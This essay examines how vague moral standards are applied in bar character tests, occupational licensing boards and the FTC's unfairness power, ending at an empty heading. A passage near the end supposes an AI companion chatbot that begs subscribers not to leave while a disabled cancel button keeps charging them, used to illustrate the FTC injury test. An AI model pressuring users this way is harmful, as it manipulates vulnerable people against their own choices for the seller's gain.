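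The test therefore strayed from its stated purpose almost as soon as states began to enforce it seriously. Its wording stayed the same, but examiners read into it whatever worried the profession at the time. The hostility to immigrants was an ugly form of moralism because it treated a person's origins as a fault. The wish to limit competition suggests capture, which is a more familiar complaint about licensing boards in other trades.

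In the 1950s the committees were looking for Communists. Rudolph Schware had belonged to the Communist Party as a young man, from 1932 to 1940. He had used false names in the 1930s because, he said, employers would not hire Jews. Police had also arrested him during a dock strike, but he was not convicted. He then served in the army during the Second World War and went to law school. New Mexico's examiners refused to let him take the bar exam. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Schware, holding that any qualification a state sets for lawyers must have a "rational connection" with the applicant's fitness or capacity to practise law. The evidence about his distant past did not meet that standard, and nobody had produced evidence of later misconduct.

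On the same day, the Court ruled for Raphael Konigsberg, whom California had turned down after he refused to answer questions about Communist membership. The majority found that neither his silence nor his newspaper articles criticising the government showed bad character. Justice Hugo Black called good moral character a vague qualification, "easily adapted to fit personal views and predilections".

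State courts later applied the rational connection rule to sexual conduct. In 1978 Florida's supreme court held that homosexual orientation alone did not disqualify an applicant. In 1979 Virginia's supreme court ruled for Bonnie Cord, whom a judge had refused to certify because she lived with a man she was not married to. The court said her living arrangements might be unacceptable to some people but had no rational connection to her fitness to practise law. Levin thinks committees have mostly lost interest in such matters, though in 2022 one applicant told her that a New York interviewer had asked whether the applicant's children all had the same father.

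### What the rational connection rule left alone

The Supreme Court left good character undefined and the burden of proof unchanged, and examiners could still demand answers. When Konigsberg went back to California's committee, he again refused to discuss Communist membership, and the committee rejected him for obstructing its inquiry. In 1961 the Court upheld that decision 5–4. It held that California could refuse an applicant who would not cooperate with its investigation, even though it could not infer bad character from his silence.

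George Anastaplo lost by the same margin on the same day. He was an air force veteran who had done well at the University of Chicago's law school, and the Illinois committee had no evidence that he had ever been a Communist. Its members became suspicious after he defended the right of revolution set out in the Declaration of Independence, and he refused on principle to answer their questions about his political affiliations. Black, now in dissent, thought that Anastaplo's stand showed the kind of courage the profession needed. Anastaplo never practised law.

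Under these decisions, an applicant with a clean record could fail because of how he behaved towards the committee. In 1971 the Court narrowed the political questions that states could ask. It stopped Arizona and Ohio from excluding applicants who would not answer broad questions about their memberships, but allowed more limited questions in New York. Examiners still treat cooperation as evidence of character in cases that have nothing to do with politics. In 2017 Ohio turned away an applicant who would not detail every traffic violation of the past ten years. He had given his driver's licence number and a three-year driving record, admitted to "many" violations, and added provocative remarks about the question. The same year, a Rhode Island applicant failed partly because he resisted handing over papers from a custody dispute. Massachusetts, where he was also applying, had not asked for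 them.

Candour matters in a lawyer, and a committee that let applicants choose which questions to answer would learn little. But if a question has only a weak connection with honesty towards clients, an applicant's argument with the committee about whether to answer it is also weak evidence about that honesty.

Courts can also easily find a rational connection between an applicant's conduct and fitness to practise law. In 2011 Ohio's supreme court refused to admit Hassan Jonathan Griffin, who owed about $170,000 in student loans and $16,500 on credit cards. He was working part-time for a public defender's office and hoped for a full-time post there once he passed the bar exam. The court held that he had neglected his financial obligations, because he had no feasible plan for paying his debts and had not looked for full-time work elsewhere. It let him apply again later. A lawyer who badly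 needs money may be tempted to take it from a client, so the court could connect debt with fitness. But nobody had accused Griffin of stealing, most of his debt had paid for his education, and he would find it harder to repay without a licence.

### Whether past conduct predicts dishonesty

Screening is meant to protect clients, most of whom cannot judge a lawyer's honesty before hiring one, and some of whom never find out that a lawyer has cheated them. Disciplinary authorities can act only after the misconduct, when the money may be gone. Supporters also expect the test to deter misconduct by making students more careful and by discouraging dishonest people from entering the profession.

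Some cases fit this defence well. In 2014 California's supreme court unanimously refused to admit Stephen Glass to the bar. As a journalist, he had invented people, quotations and events in dozens of magazine articles, then forged notes to deceive the editors checking them. The court was not convinced that he had reformed. The test is meant to screen out people who repeatedly lie to those who trust them, as Glass had. But committees investigate every applicant, so the defence needs more than such extreme cases.

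Rhode returned to the subject in *Virtue and the Law* (2018), which also covers other licensed occupations and immigration. She used psychological research to question the legal premise that people have a settled character that predicts their behaviour in any situation. She cites a 1973 experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students to another building past a man slumped in a doorway. Of the students who had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 10 per cent of those who had been told they were late.

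That experiment was small and tested kindness under time pressure, not theft from a client's account. It shows that circumstances can matter a great deal, but some people may still be more honest than others. Levin reviews more direct evidence about behaviour at work. Traits such as conscientiousness correlate with ethical behaviour, but even the standardised integrity tests that employers use to screen job applicants predict misconduct only modestly. The workplace and the particular temptation also affect what people do, and a bar committee knows nothing about either when it judges an applicant. It also relies on interviews and old records instead of a standardised test.

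Two published studies have compared what applicants told bar examiners with their later disciplinary records. A 1992 Minnesota study suggested a link between some kinds of earlier conduct and later discipline, but Levin does not consider its design rigorous. She did the other study with Christine Zozula and Peter Siegelman, following lawyers admitted in Connecticut from 1989 to 1992. By 2009 the state had disciplined 152 of them, and the researchers compared these with 1,198 who had never been disciplined.

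Nothing on the application forms greatly changed the likelihood that a lawyer would later be disciplined. Overdue credit card accounts raised it by 2.7 per cent, which gives slight support to the Ohio court's worry about debt. Being male raised it by 2.5 per cent, though no committee would refuse an applicant for that reason. A history of mental health problems raised it by 2.2 per cent, but only for the milder penalties. The researchers also tried and failed to build a model that would identify future offenders from all this information combined.

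The study relied on disciplinary records, which miss dishonesty that nobody reports, and the researchers could not follow applicants whom Connecticut had turned away. But Connecticut refused only about 0.14 per cent of applicants in those years, too few to explain why the forms predicted so little about the lawyers it admitted.

Even a much better warning sign would produce many mistakes, because serious misconduct is uncommon. Suppose a state eventually disciplines 3 in every 100 lawyers, and some item on the form doubles an applicant's risk. If examiners refused everyone with that item, they would exclude about 94 people who would never have been disciplined for every 6 who would.

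The test's deterrent effect is harder to measure. In the 1970s a member of a New York character committee objected to publishing refusal figures because they would "ruin the mystique of the committee" by revealing how few people it turned down. If applicants overestimate the risk of refusal, the test may deter more people than the actual refusal rate would justify. In a Stanford survey of 47 people with criminal records who were considering law school, more than half named the character inquiry among their top three reasons for not applying. The survey shows that the test discourages people, but not whether they would have made dishonest lawyers. Questions about mental health have a worse effect, because they discourage some students from seeking treatment that might make them safer lawyers.

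### Criminal records and reform

As examiners lost interest in politics and sex, criminal records became the main source of disputes. Swisher counted published decisions over a quarter century and found more cases about applicants' criminal records, and more refusals, than ever before. He had expected to find that states had relaxed. Published decisions are an uncertain guide to what committees do, since about half of jurisdictions publish none about first-time applicants. The rise could also mean that more people with records were applying, or that more of them appealed.

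States treat criminal records very differently. Mississippi automatically excludes most people with felony convictions. Oregon excludes anyone whose crime would have led to disbarment if a practising lawyer had committed it. Arizona presumes that applicants convicted of a felony or certain misdemeanours are unfit, but lets them prove that they have changed. Most other states decide case by case. Mississippi's rule gives applicants more certainty than an open-ended test would and spares them the cost of a law degree they cannot use, but it excludes people who committed their crimes decades ago.

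*Virtue and the Law* cites research by Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura, who found that young people who were arrested once and then stayed out of trouble were no more likely to be arrested than others of their age after roughly four to eight years, depending on the offence. The research covered arrests in general, not dishonesty at work, but it supports Levin's proposal to limit many of the questions to the previous five years.

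Some courts have become more willing to overrule their bar admission boards. Abby Padlock was arrested in 2015 while helping to drive 114 pounds of marijuana from Oregon to Wisconsin, and later disclosed too little about it when she applied to law school. At her bar hearing, she answered a board member's question by disclosing an earlier drug deal that nobody had prosecuted, and the board used this against her. Wisconsin's supreme court overruled the board in 2021. It said that neither application form had asked about conduct the authorities never investigated, and that expecting applicants to volunteer it would disadvantage the honest ones.

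Other reforms change the procedure. Almost half of jurisdictions now offer conditional admission, which lets a lawyer practise while regulators monitor them. Regulators can then see how the lawyer behaves in practice, which an interview cannot show. Florida used conditional admission for 38 people between 2020 and August 2022. In 2019 the conference of state chief justices urged bar examiners to ask about conduct instead of mental health conditions, but the National Conference's form still asked about conditions when Levin wrote in 2023. State boards are the National Conference's main customers, and she suspects that neither wants a shorter form, since the form's length helps to justify a fee of $395 for a recent graduate.

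Secrecy makes unequal treatment hard to detect. Washington's board rejected Tara Simmons in 2017 because of convictions for theft, drugs and illegal possession of a gun, although she had rebuilt her life since 2011. The board also complained that her "acquired fame" had given her a sense of entitlement. The state's supreme court unanimously overruled the board that November and published its reasons in 2018. An earlier board had approved a man with a similar history, and the court found no adequate difference between his attitude and hers "except for their gender". The judges could make that comparison because they knew about both cases. Most character committees do not publish their decisions, and in recent years only seven jurisdictions have released any figures about them.

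## Licensing boards run by the trades they license

State boards made up mainly of practitioners regulate most licensed occupations other than law. Like bar committees, many of these boards judge applicants' character. They also test skills, discipline licence holders and decide which work unlicensed people may not do, even if they would charge less.

### From physicians to barbers

An 1882 West Virginia law required physicians to have a certificate from the State Board of Health. To get one, a physician needed a diploma from a "reputable" medical college, ten years of practice in the state before March 1881, or a pass in the board's examination. Frank Dent had practised only since 1876, so he presented a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati. The board rejected him because the college was not reputable under its definition. A court fined him $50 for practising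 without a certificate.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). Justice Stephen Field wrote that anyone may need a doctor but "comparatively few can judge" a doctor's learning and skill, so the state can require doctors to prove both to someone able to judge them. The requirements must relate to the occupation, and people must be able to meet them by reasonable study. Field did not examine how the board had decided that Dent's college was disreputable. He wrote that the state's courts could provide a remedy if the board had been unfair, and that Dent had not tried taking the examination.

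Field's argument is strongest where mistakes are dangerous and customers cannot foresee them. A bad haircut is harmless and easy to notice, but courts came to accept licences for barbers too. *Regulation of Barbers*, an early law review article, quotes the principle they relied on, that the police power extends "to all the great public needs". A note from 1980, *State Regulation of Psychologists*, lists later decisions that upheld licences for taxi drivers and landscape architects.

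By 1952 the states had licensed more than 80 occupations, including junk dealers, according to the New York Supreme Court's *Brown v. Murphy* (1962). Courts occasionally objected. Haggerty (2018), in *How Occupational Licensing Laws Harm Public Safety and the Formerly Incarcerated*, mentions a 1949 North Carolina ruling against a licence for photographers, whose work the court considered harmless. Licensing spread because legislators kept applying an argument about medicine to trades it fitted less well. This was not drift, since each new licence generally needed its own statute.

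Plemmons and Timmons, in *Occupational Licensing*, report that about 5 per cent of American workers needed a licence in the early 1950s and about 22 per cent do now. Estimates vary with the survey and the definition. Klein (2022), in *Occupational Licensing*, puts the share at about 30 per cent, across some 1,100 occupations.

### Who asks for a licence

Rottenberg (1962), in *The Economics of Occupational Licensing*, observed that requests for licensing almost always came from people already in the trade. One might expect customers to make these requests if licensing mainly protected them. In *The Abuse of Occupational Licensing* (1976), the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn argued that licensing always ends up protecting trades from newcomers, although the trades always say they want to protect an uninformed public. He added that most licensing boards consisted of people "drawn from and devoted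 to furthering the interests of the licensed occupations".

The Commission on California State Government Organization and Economy reached a similar view of the trades then lobbying the state legislature for licensing. It held that only protection of the public could justify a licence, and found that none of the new applicants met that test. It also wanted the state to abolish several existing boards.

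Some trades have sought a licence in self-defence. In 1948 a New York senator proposed that only physicians should diagnose or treat mental disorders, which would have put most clinical psychologists out of work. Psychologists helped to defeat the proposal and then campaigned for their own licensing law. Psychiatrists and the American Medical Association opposed it, and Governor Thomas Dewey vetoed one version in 1951, partly because of their objections. A law finally passed in 1956. At a symposium in 1950, psychologists had said that they wanted licences mainly to protect the public, but admitted that they also wanted to protect themselves. Both motives can be sincere, so it is hard to judge a licence by its supporters' motives.

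The Pacific Legal Foundation's *Choosing the Gatekeepers* points out that state law usually reserves most seats on a licensing board for licence holders. The foundation campaigns against licensing rules, but few dispute this fact. The practice has a good reason behind it, since it takes a dentist to tell whether another dentist botched a root canal. A state that wanted to license AI developers would also need people who understood the work. But dentists on a board also decide what counts as dentistry, and dentists earn more if the definition is broad.

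### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

The North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners has eight members. The state's dentists elect six practising dentists, its dental hygienists elect one hygienist, and the governor appoints one member to represent consumers.

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. ABMP's *NC Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* recounts that by 2003 spas and salons were doing it for less, and dentists complained to the board. Justice Anthony Kennedy later noted that few complaints warned of harm to customers and that most were chiefly about the low prices. Eight of the ten dentists who served on the board in this period had earned substantial fees from whitening. A dentist on the board ran its investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part.

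The state's dental law did not specify whether teeth whitening was dentistry. The board could have asked a court to decide, or made a formal rule, which an independent state commission would have reviewed. Instead, from 2006 it sent whitening businesses and their suppliers at least 47 letters ordering them to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. TDMR's *Industry Capture of Dental Boards 10 Years after NC Dental* reports that the board also wrote to the managers of shopping malls where whiteners rented space. The businesses closed or stopped whitening teeth, although no court had ruled that they were breaking the law.

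In June 2010 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, charged the board with shutting competitors out of the market. The board replied that it was a state agency, and the Supreme Court has exempted states' own policies from federal antitrust law since 1943. The FTC (2011) rejected this defence because no state official had authorised or supervised the letters. That December it found that the board had broken the law and barred it from ordering whiteners to stop, though the board could still take them to court.

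A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2013. One of the judges, Barbara Keenan, accepted that the board had wanted to stop a practice it considered unsafe. Whitening by untrained staff at a mall kiosk may well carry some risk, and the board could have presented evidence of that risk to a judge.

The Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three in February 2015. It held that a state wishing to "rely on active market participants as regulators" must actively supervise them if it wants them to be immune, as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2015). The supervisor cannot be in the same business, must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change it. It is not enough that somebody could have reviewed the decision. Kennedy thought that, even without bad faith, professionals' ethical standards could blend with their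 commercial interests until the professionals themselves could not tell the two apart.

Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that practitioners had sat on medical and dental boards since states first created them, and that North Carolina was entitled to let dentists regulate dentistry. He also pointed out, correctly, that an industry can capture regulators who do not belong to it. But the North Carolina board is still one of the clearest cases of capture on record, because its members sold the service they were restricting, the complaints were about price, and the board avoided every procedure in which an outsider would have checked its reasoning.

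The ruling let the dentists stay on the board. A state can comply by having an official approve the board's decisions, and an official who knows nothing about dentistry may approve whatever the board recommends. But the official would at least have to take responsibility for those decisions.

### Monks, pastors and caskets

Antitrust law does not help someone whom the legislature itself has shut out of a trade. Nathaniel Craigmiles, a pastor in Chattanooga, sold caskets from a shop, which Tennessee law allowed only licensed funeral directors to do. Getting the licence took two years of training, little of it about caskets. The state argued that a badly made casket might leak and spread disease. In *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), a federal appeals court replied that Tennessee allowed burial without a casket and that funeral directors could sell leaky ones. The law only protected funeral directors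 from competition, and the court held that this was not a legitimate purpose.

Two years later another appeals court upheld a nearly identical law in Oklahoma. It reasoned that states routinely favour particular industries, and that the Constitution does not forbid them to do so within their own borders.

The third case came from Louisiana, where the Benedictine monks of St Joseph Abbey made plain wooden caskets to support themselves. The state's funeral board, eight of whose nine members came from the industry, ordered them to stop. In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), a federal appeals court ruled for the monks. The court accepted that a state may protect an industry if doing so also serves the public in some way, but it found no such benefit. Louisiana did not regulate how caskets were built or require funeral directors to know anything about them. *Occupational Licensing* (2014),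 a law journal article, contrasts these rulings and similar ones from Mississippi and Georgia with scholars' arguments that protectionism is a legitimate aim.

In 2015, five months after the North Carolina decision, a fourth appeals court upheld a Connecticut rule that only dentists could aim a whitening lamp at a customer's mouth. The court reasoned that the lamp might conceivably cause harm, and a majority of the judges added that a wish to favour dentists would have been enough to justify the rule. If they are right, the Constitution offers almost no defence against capture that a legislature has approved. Even under the stricter view, a state needs only a plausible link to health or safety, and a dental board can show such a link more easily than a casket seller's rivals can.

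### Wages, prices, entry and quality

Court cases show what particular boards did, but not whether licensing in general leaves the public worse off. Better studies of that question compare the same occupation in states that license it and states that do not. Comparing licensed workers with unlicensed ones does not settle it, because the two groups differ in training and much else.

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) estimates that licensing an occupation raises its hourly wages by about 15 per cent and reduces employment in it by about 29 per cent. Customers pay more, but they also seem to value the service more, which offsets about 80 per cent of the price increase. Workers are worse off too, because their extra pay covers only about 60 per cent of the cost of the required training, and they bear most of the overall loss. On balance,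 licensing reduces the value that the occupation creates for workers and customers by about 12 per cent. These estimates are for occupations that only some states license, so they are of little use in judging the licensing of surgeons, which every state requires.

In *How Much of Barrier to Entry Is Occupational Licensing?* (2019), Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared areas on either side of state borders and found that licensing reduced the number of people in an occupation by 17 to 27 per cent. *The Influence of Occupational Licensing and Regulation* (2017) reports that in Britain the wage advantage of licensed workers grows with the number of years since licensing began, as one would expect if licensing gradually restricts the supply of new workers.

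The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *How Does Occupational Licensing Affect US Consumers and Workers* (2020) cites national totals of 2.8 million lost jobs and $203 billion a year in costs to consumers, but describes both figures as rough.

Higher prices might be worth paying for better work. Kleiner and three colleagues tested this in 2016 with insurance claims from states that changed their rules on nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training. Rules that kept these nurses under doctors' supervision raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 per cent, but the researchers found little sign that they affected infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Chiara Farronato and colleagues, in *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2024), studied a website where people hire plumbers, electricians and other home services. Where licensing was stricter, customers received fewer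 bids and paid higher prices, but were no more satisfied. Customer ratings are a weak test of safety, however, since bad wiring may not cause a fire for years.

The best evidence that licensing has benefits comes from midwifery. States and cities began licensing midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), by Mark Anderson and colleagues, used those differences to find that licensing reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 per cent. Midwifery was the kind of work Field had in mind, because a mistake could kill and few mothers could judge a midwife's training. The finding therefore supports licensing where his reasoning applies, but is much weaker evidence for licensing other trades.

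### What licensed professionals may say

Boards can also punish licence holders for what they say. Competitors gain little from this, so the main danger is moralism or political use rather than capture.

In July 2021 the Federation of State Medical Boards warned doctors that they could lose their licences for spreading false information about COVID-19 vaccines, but few lost them. In *Medical Board Discipline of Physicians for Spreading Medical Misinformation* (2024), Richard Saver examined more than 3,000 disciplinary proceedings in the five most populous states. He found only six instances of discipline for misleading the public at large, while negligence came up more than 1,900 times. His count does not measure how many doctors kept quiet because of the warning.

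California tried to give its medical board a more definite rule. A 2022 law let the board discipline doctors who gave patients false information about COVID-19 that was "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus". A federal judge blocked the law in January 2023, partly because there was no clear way to identify a consensus about a new disease, and the legislature repealed it that year. Suits over COVID-19 misinformation policies were still pending against medical boards in California and Washington in 2026, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026).

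The Supreme Court case Chiles v. Salazar has made such discipline harder to defend. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking with them. Some of her clients, including minors, want to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at ease with their bodies. In 2019 Colorado banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Counsellors who broke the ban could be fined, put on probation or stripped of their licence. The law allowed them to support a client's "identity exploration" or gender transition. Two lower courts treated the ban as a regulation of professional conduct, so the state needed only a reasonable basis for it.

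On 31 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled eight to one for Chiles in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the state could not turn her words into conduct by calling them treatment. The law let her express one view to a client and punished her for expressing the opposite one, so the lower courts should have applied a much stricter test. The Court sent the case back to them. Its ruling covered only talk therapy, because Chiles had not objected to the ban on physical methods such as electric shocks.

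Colorado argued that states have always licensed medicine. Gorsuch answered that licensing laws traditionally dealt with a practitioner's qualifications, not opinions. He also distinguished Colorado's law from malpractice suits, since a patient who sues has to prove an injury, while Colorado could take away a licence without showing that anyone had been hurt. He recalled that psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder. On Colorado's reasoning, a state could then have punished counsellors for telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them.

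In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson quoted *Dent* on the long history of medical licensing and argued that licensing has always required doctors to meet a standard of care as well as prove their knowledge. Every such standard favours some views over others, she wrote, since a state may forbid a dietician to tell an anorexic patient to eat less. She cited findings by the American Psychological Association that conversion therapy does not work and that patients report depression and suicidal thoughts afterwards. Legislators can change the law if medical opinion changes.

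Colorado's legislature named the treatment it was banning, so the law was not an open-ended mandate. It was not plainly moralism either, since there was evidence of harm, which the majority did not try to refute. But the decision may matter more for boards with vaguer powers. Jackson listed state rules that require therapists to serve a client's "best interests", or let a board discipline anyone who is "incompetent". A board can apply these rules to talk therapy only by disapproving of something the therapist said. Jackson feared that the decision had made them unenforceable against therapists who only talk.

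Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the majority, thought that many of these rules might survive because they do not favour one side of a public debate, but she left the question for a later case. Until courts answer it, a board punishing a therapist for words alone will have a stronger case if it can show that the words injured a patient.

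## How the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices was narrowed

The FTC can now declare a business practice unfair only if it shows that the practice injures consumers. Under criteria it adopted in 1964, it could also condemn a practice as "immoral". The commissioners stopped using that criterion in 1980, after a fight with Congress over television advertising to children, and Congress wrote their narrower test into law in 1994. Bar examiners and the FCC still apply terms that no legislature has defined, so comparing them with the FTC can help show what a definition changes.

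### From cigarettes to funerals

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop "unfair methods of competition". It chose not to define them because anyone who tried to define them all "would undertake an endless task" (FTC 1980). In 1938 Congress added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", so that the commission could protect consumers as well as honest competitors. A seller can treat people unfairly without deceiving them. But Beales, who directed the commission's consumer protection bureau in the early 2000s, found that for a quarter of a century it usually called a practice "unfair and deceptive" and did not try to separate the two.

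In January 1964 the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer in men. A week later the FTC proposed health warnings on cigarettes. When it issued the rule that July, it explained what it would consider in deciding whether a practice was unfair:

1. Does the practice conflict with public policy, whether that policy comes from legislation, court decisions or some other source?
2. Is it "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous"?
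3. Does it do substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses?

The commission did not say that a practice had to meet all three criteria, so an official who thought a practice immoral might not need to show that it had hurt anyone.

The cigarette rule never took effect, because Congress replaced it with a milder warning. But its criteria survived, as MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz recount in *Three Rules and a Constitution*. In 1972 the Supreme Court quoted them with apparent approval in a case about Sperry & Hutchinson, a trading-stamp company, and added that the commission, "like a court of equity", could consider public values beyond those in the antitrust laws. The Court did not uphold the FTC's order against the company, and Beales regards the passage as unnecessary to the decision, but the commission took it as permission to consider such values.

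Three years later Congress confirmed that the FTC could write rules for whole industries. Between 1971 and 1980 the commission proposed more than two dozen. Some addressed clear harms to consumers, including one that would require funeral directors to tell the truth and list their prices. The FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, told senators about a Connecticut widow who had wanted a cheap cremation for her husband. The funeral director sold her an expensive casket by falsely claiming the law required one.

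Other proposals, none of which became rules, had weaker support. The commission's staff wanted advertisers of non-prescription drugs to use only the exact words that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required on labels, reasoning that those words were public policy. Beales says nobody had asked whether other truthful words harmed anyone. According to MacLeod and colleagues, Pertschuk also suggested using the power against companies that hired illegal immigrants, cheated on their taxes or repeatedly broke environmental laws. That would have been drift, because Congress had meant the power to protect people from the businesses they buy from.

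### Sugar and small children

In 1978 the FTC proposed to ban all television advertising aimed at children under eight, as well as advertising of the most sugary foods to children under twelve. Companies that advertised other sugared foods to the older children would have had to pay for health messages. The FTC's staff argued in a 346-page report that young children do not understand that a commercial is trying to sell them something, and that the advertising made them eat more of the foods that rotted their teeth. The head of the FDA supported the idea.

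In an editorial on 1 March, the *Washington Post* called the plan "preposterous" and warned that the FTC would become "a great national nanny". Pertschuk (1981), in *Stoning the National Nanny*, remembered the editorial as devastating because the *Post* was normally on the commission's side. He had expected few politicians to defend junk food against children's health, but now his opponents were defending parents against the government. Herrine, in *Historicizing Consumer Protection*, points out that the *Post* did not mention its own dependence on advertising or its parent company's ownership of television stations.

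The proposal was partly moralistic. The 1978 report called advertising to young children "unconscionable", and *The "Kid-Vid" Crusade* (Foote and Mnookin, 1980) quotes Pertschuk, who began explaining why the commission had taken up the issue with the words "Setting legal theory aside". But the staff had also named a specific harm, and dentists and paediatricians had asked the commission to act. The proposal's main weakness was that the FTC sought a sweeping ban before it had the evidence to support one.

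Three years of research and hearings did not produce that evidence. In 1981 the staff still believed that young children could not fully understand commercials, but they could not conclude that the advertising changed children's attitudes to food or that the advertised foods were causing tooth decay. They also could not design a ban that covered the right advertisements without suppressing many others. The commission dropped the proposal. Pertschuk attributed this to political pressure, and MacLeod and colleagues agree that such pressure was the motive. But the evidence missing in 1981 had also been missing in 1978. Because the commission had to hold hearings before it could impose the ban, no company ever had to obey it.

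### Congress's response in 1980

The industries organized against the proposal before the hearings had finished. Pertschuk cites a newspaper report that opponents of the children's proposal had raised $16 million to fight it, and their chief lobbyist told him that 32 companies and associations were working together. Businesses with complaints about other rules joined them. Riegel (1981) describes in *The FTC in the 1980's* how they concentrated on a bill that the commission needed every three years to renew its authority.

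At Senate hearings in autumn 1979, Pertschuk admitted that some of the FTC's proposals had been too broad and could have been too burdensome, but pointed out that no witness had criticised a rule the commission had put into force. The House then voted two to one to stop the funeral rule. One congressman, usually an ally, told Pertschuk he could not help because a funeral director had been his campaign treasurer for ten years.

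President Carter met the negotiators from both houses on 24 April 1980 and told them which provisions he would veto. The next day the attorney general, Benjamin Civiletti, advised that a federal agency without funding had to stop work. The FTC's money ran out days later, while some House members were refusing to provide more until Carter signed limits on its powers. According to Nextgov's *That time one agency shut down for one day and changed government* (2025), the FTC was the first agency to close for this reason, and almost all of its 1,600 employees had to stay home. Beales treats the closure as a sign of how angry Congress was and says it lasted several days. It lasted one day, and before Civiletti's opinion the staff would have kept working.

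The resulting law, the FTC Improvements Act of 1980, stopped the commission from basing any new advertising rule on unfairness. The inquiry into children's advertising could continue only if the staff could show deception. The commission had to publish an analysis of each proposed rule, and Congress could veto a final rule by a vote of both houses. The commission could study the insurance industry only when a congressional committee asked, and it had to drop a case about the Formica trademark. Carter had saved the funeral rule and a monopoly case against Sunkist, the fruit growers' cooperative, by threatening to veto the bill.

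Historians and former officials disagree about why Congress did this. Beales blames the commission's overreach, but he adapted his history from a monograph he had co-written for the Association of National Advertisers. Herrine (2021), in *The Folklore of Unfairness*, argues that the FTC's programme was popular and that the businesses whose profits it threatened led the backlash. Public opinion at the time is hard to judge. A writer in *Regulation* magazine (1980) thought that few agencies had lost public favour so quickly, while Pertschuk counted nearly a hundred newspaper editorials attacking Congress for its treatment of the commission.

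The contents of the bills are better evidence than either side's account. The provisions protecting Sunkist, Formica and funeral directors who hid their prices were favours to particular industries, because a fear that the FTC was imposing its morals on the country gave legislators no reason to include them. The required analysis of new rules was a correction, and Pertschuk had accepted similar reforms. The ban on using unfairness in advertising rules was partly a correction and partly a favour, because it addressed a real fault in the children's proposal but also covered advertising to adults. When the deal was announced, Senator Robert Packwood told reporters that the groups behind it were the advertising industry, sugar and tobacco.

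Herrine and Pertschuk both say that Congress spent much of the 1970s complaining that the FTC did too little, so it is also misleading to describe the commission as an agency that had moved beyond Congress's control. The usual complaint in 1980 was that "unfair" was too vague, yet the Act did not define the word.

### The injury test

The commission supplied the definition itself. In June 1980 two of the senators who had led the campaign for the Act asked how it understood its power, and that December all five commissioners, including Pertschuk, signed a reply. They wrote that an injury to consumers makes a practice unfair if it passes three tests:

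1. **It is substantial.** Usually this means lost money or a risk to health or safety. A small loss to each of many people can be enough, but trivial or speculative harm is not.
2. **Consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.** The commission would act against sellers who obstruct people's choices, for example by hiding information or using coercion, and would not overrule choices that it merely thought unwise.
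3. **Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.** The commission also has to count what a remedy would cost, including paperwork and lost innovation.

The commissioners abandoned the "immoral, unethical" criterion. They said that the FTC had never relied on it alone and that truly unscrupulous conduct nearly always injures consumers. Public policy became mainly a way to check the evidence of injury, although a very clear policy could still be decisive. In 1994 Congress put the three tests into the statute and barred the commission from making public policy the primary basis for calling a practice unfair, though the commission may still consider it.

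### A tractor and a chatbot

Beales explains how the commission applied the test in 1984 to International Harvester, whose tractors could spurt hot fuel from the tank and cause a fire or explosion. The company had not warned buyers. Fewer than one tractor in 100,000 had caused an accident, but the injuries were severe enough to count as substantial. Farmers had no other way to learn of the risk, so they could not reasonably have avoided it. A warning would have cost the company almost nothing, so its silence had no benefit that could outweigh the injuries. The commission found the silence unfair. It did not find it deceptive, because the risk was so small that the company had not broken any implied promise that the tractors were fit for use.

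The same steps would apply to an AI product. Suppose a company charges $10 a month for an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend. When subscribers try to cancel, the chatbot begs them not to abandon it, and the cancel button does not work until they have chatted for twenty minutes. According to the company's records, 200,000 people gave up trying to cancel and paid for two more months.

- **Substantial injury:** Each subscriber lost only $20, but together they lost $4 million. In 1986 the FTC acted against the pest control company Orkin for breaking 207,000 fixed-price contracts, at a cost to each customer of about $7 a year.
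- **Reasonable avoidance:** Customers cannot easily avoid a charge if the company obstructs the way out. The begging is harder to judge, since an adult can ignore it. The 1980 statement does cover "undue influence over highly susceptible classes of purchasers", such as cancer patients who are offered false cures, so it would matter whether the company had aimed the pleas at people it knew to be isolated.
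- **Benefits:** Subscribers may value the chatbot's company a great deal, but the commission would weigh the cancellation process, not the whole product. The company could fix the button cheaply and still sell the companion.

The FTC would have a strong case about the button and a weaker one about the begging. An official whose only objection was that nobody should fall in love with software would have no case. The commissioners wrote in 1980 that they would not ban an advertisement just because it offended people's "tastes or social beliefs", and that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Under the 1964 criteria, the same official could at least have argued that the product was immoral.

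Because the test excludes emotional harm, however, the FTC would have to prove damage to users' health if the chatbot made some of them more depressed, and that could take years. It would have similar trouble with an AI model that might cause a disaster but had not yet done so. The test covers a "significant risk of concrete harm", but a company would call the danger speculative, and the FTC could not point to a record of accidents as it did with the tractors.

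### How the commission has used the test

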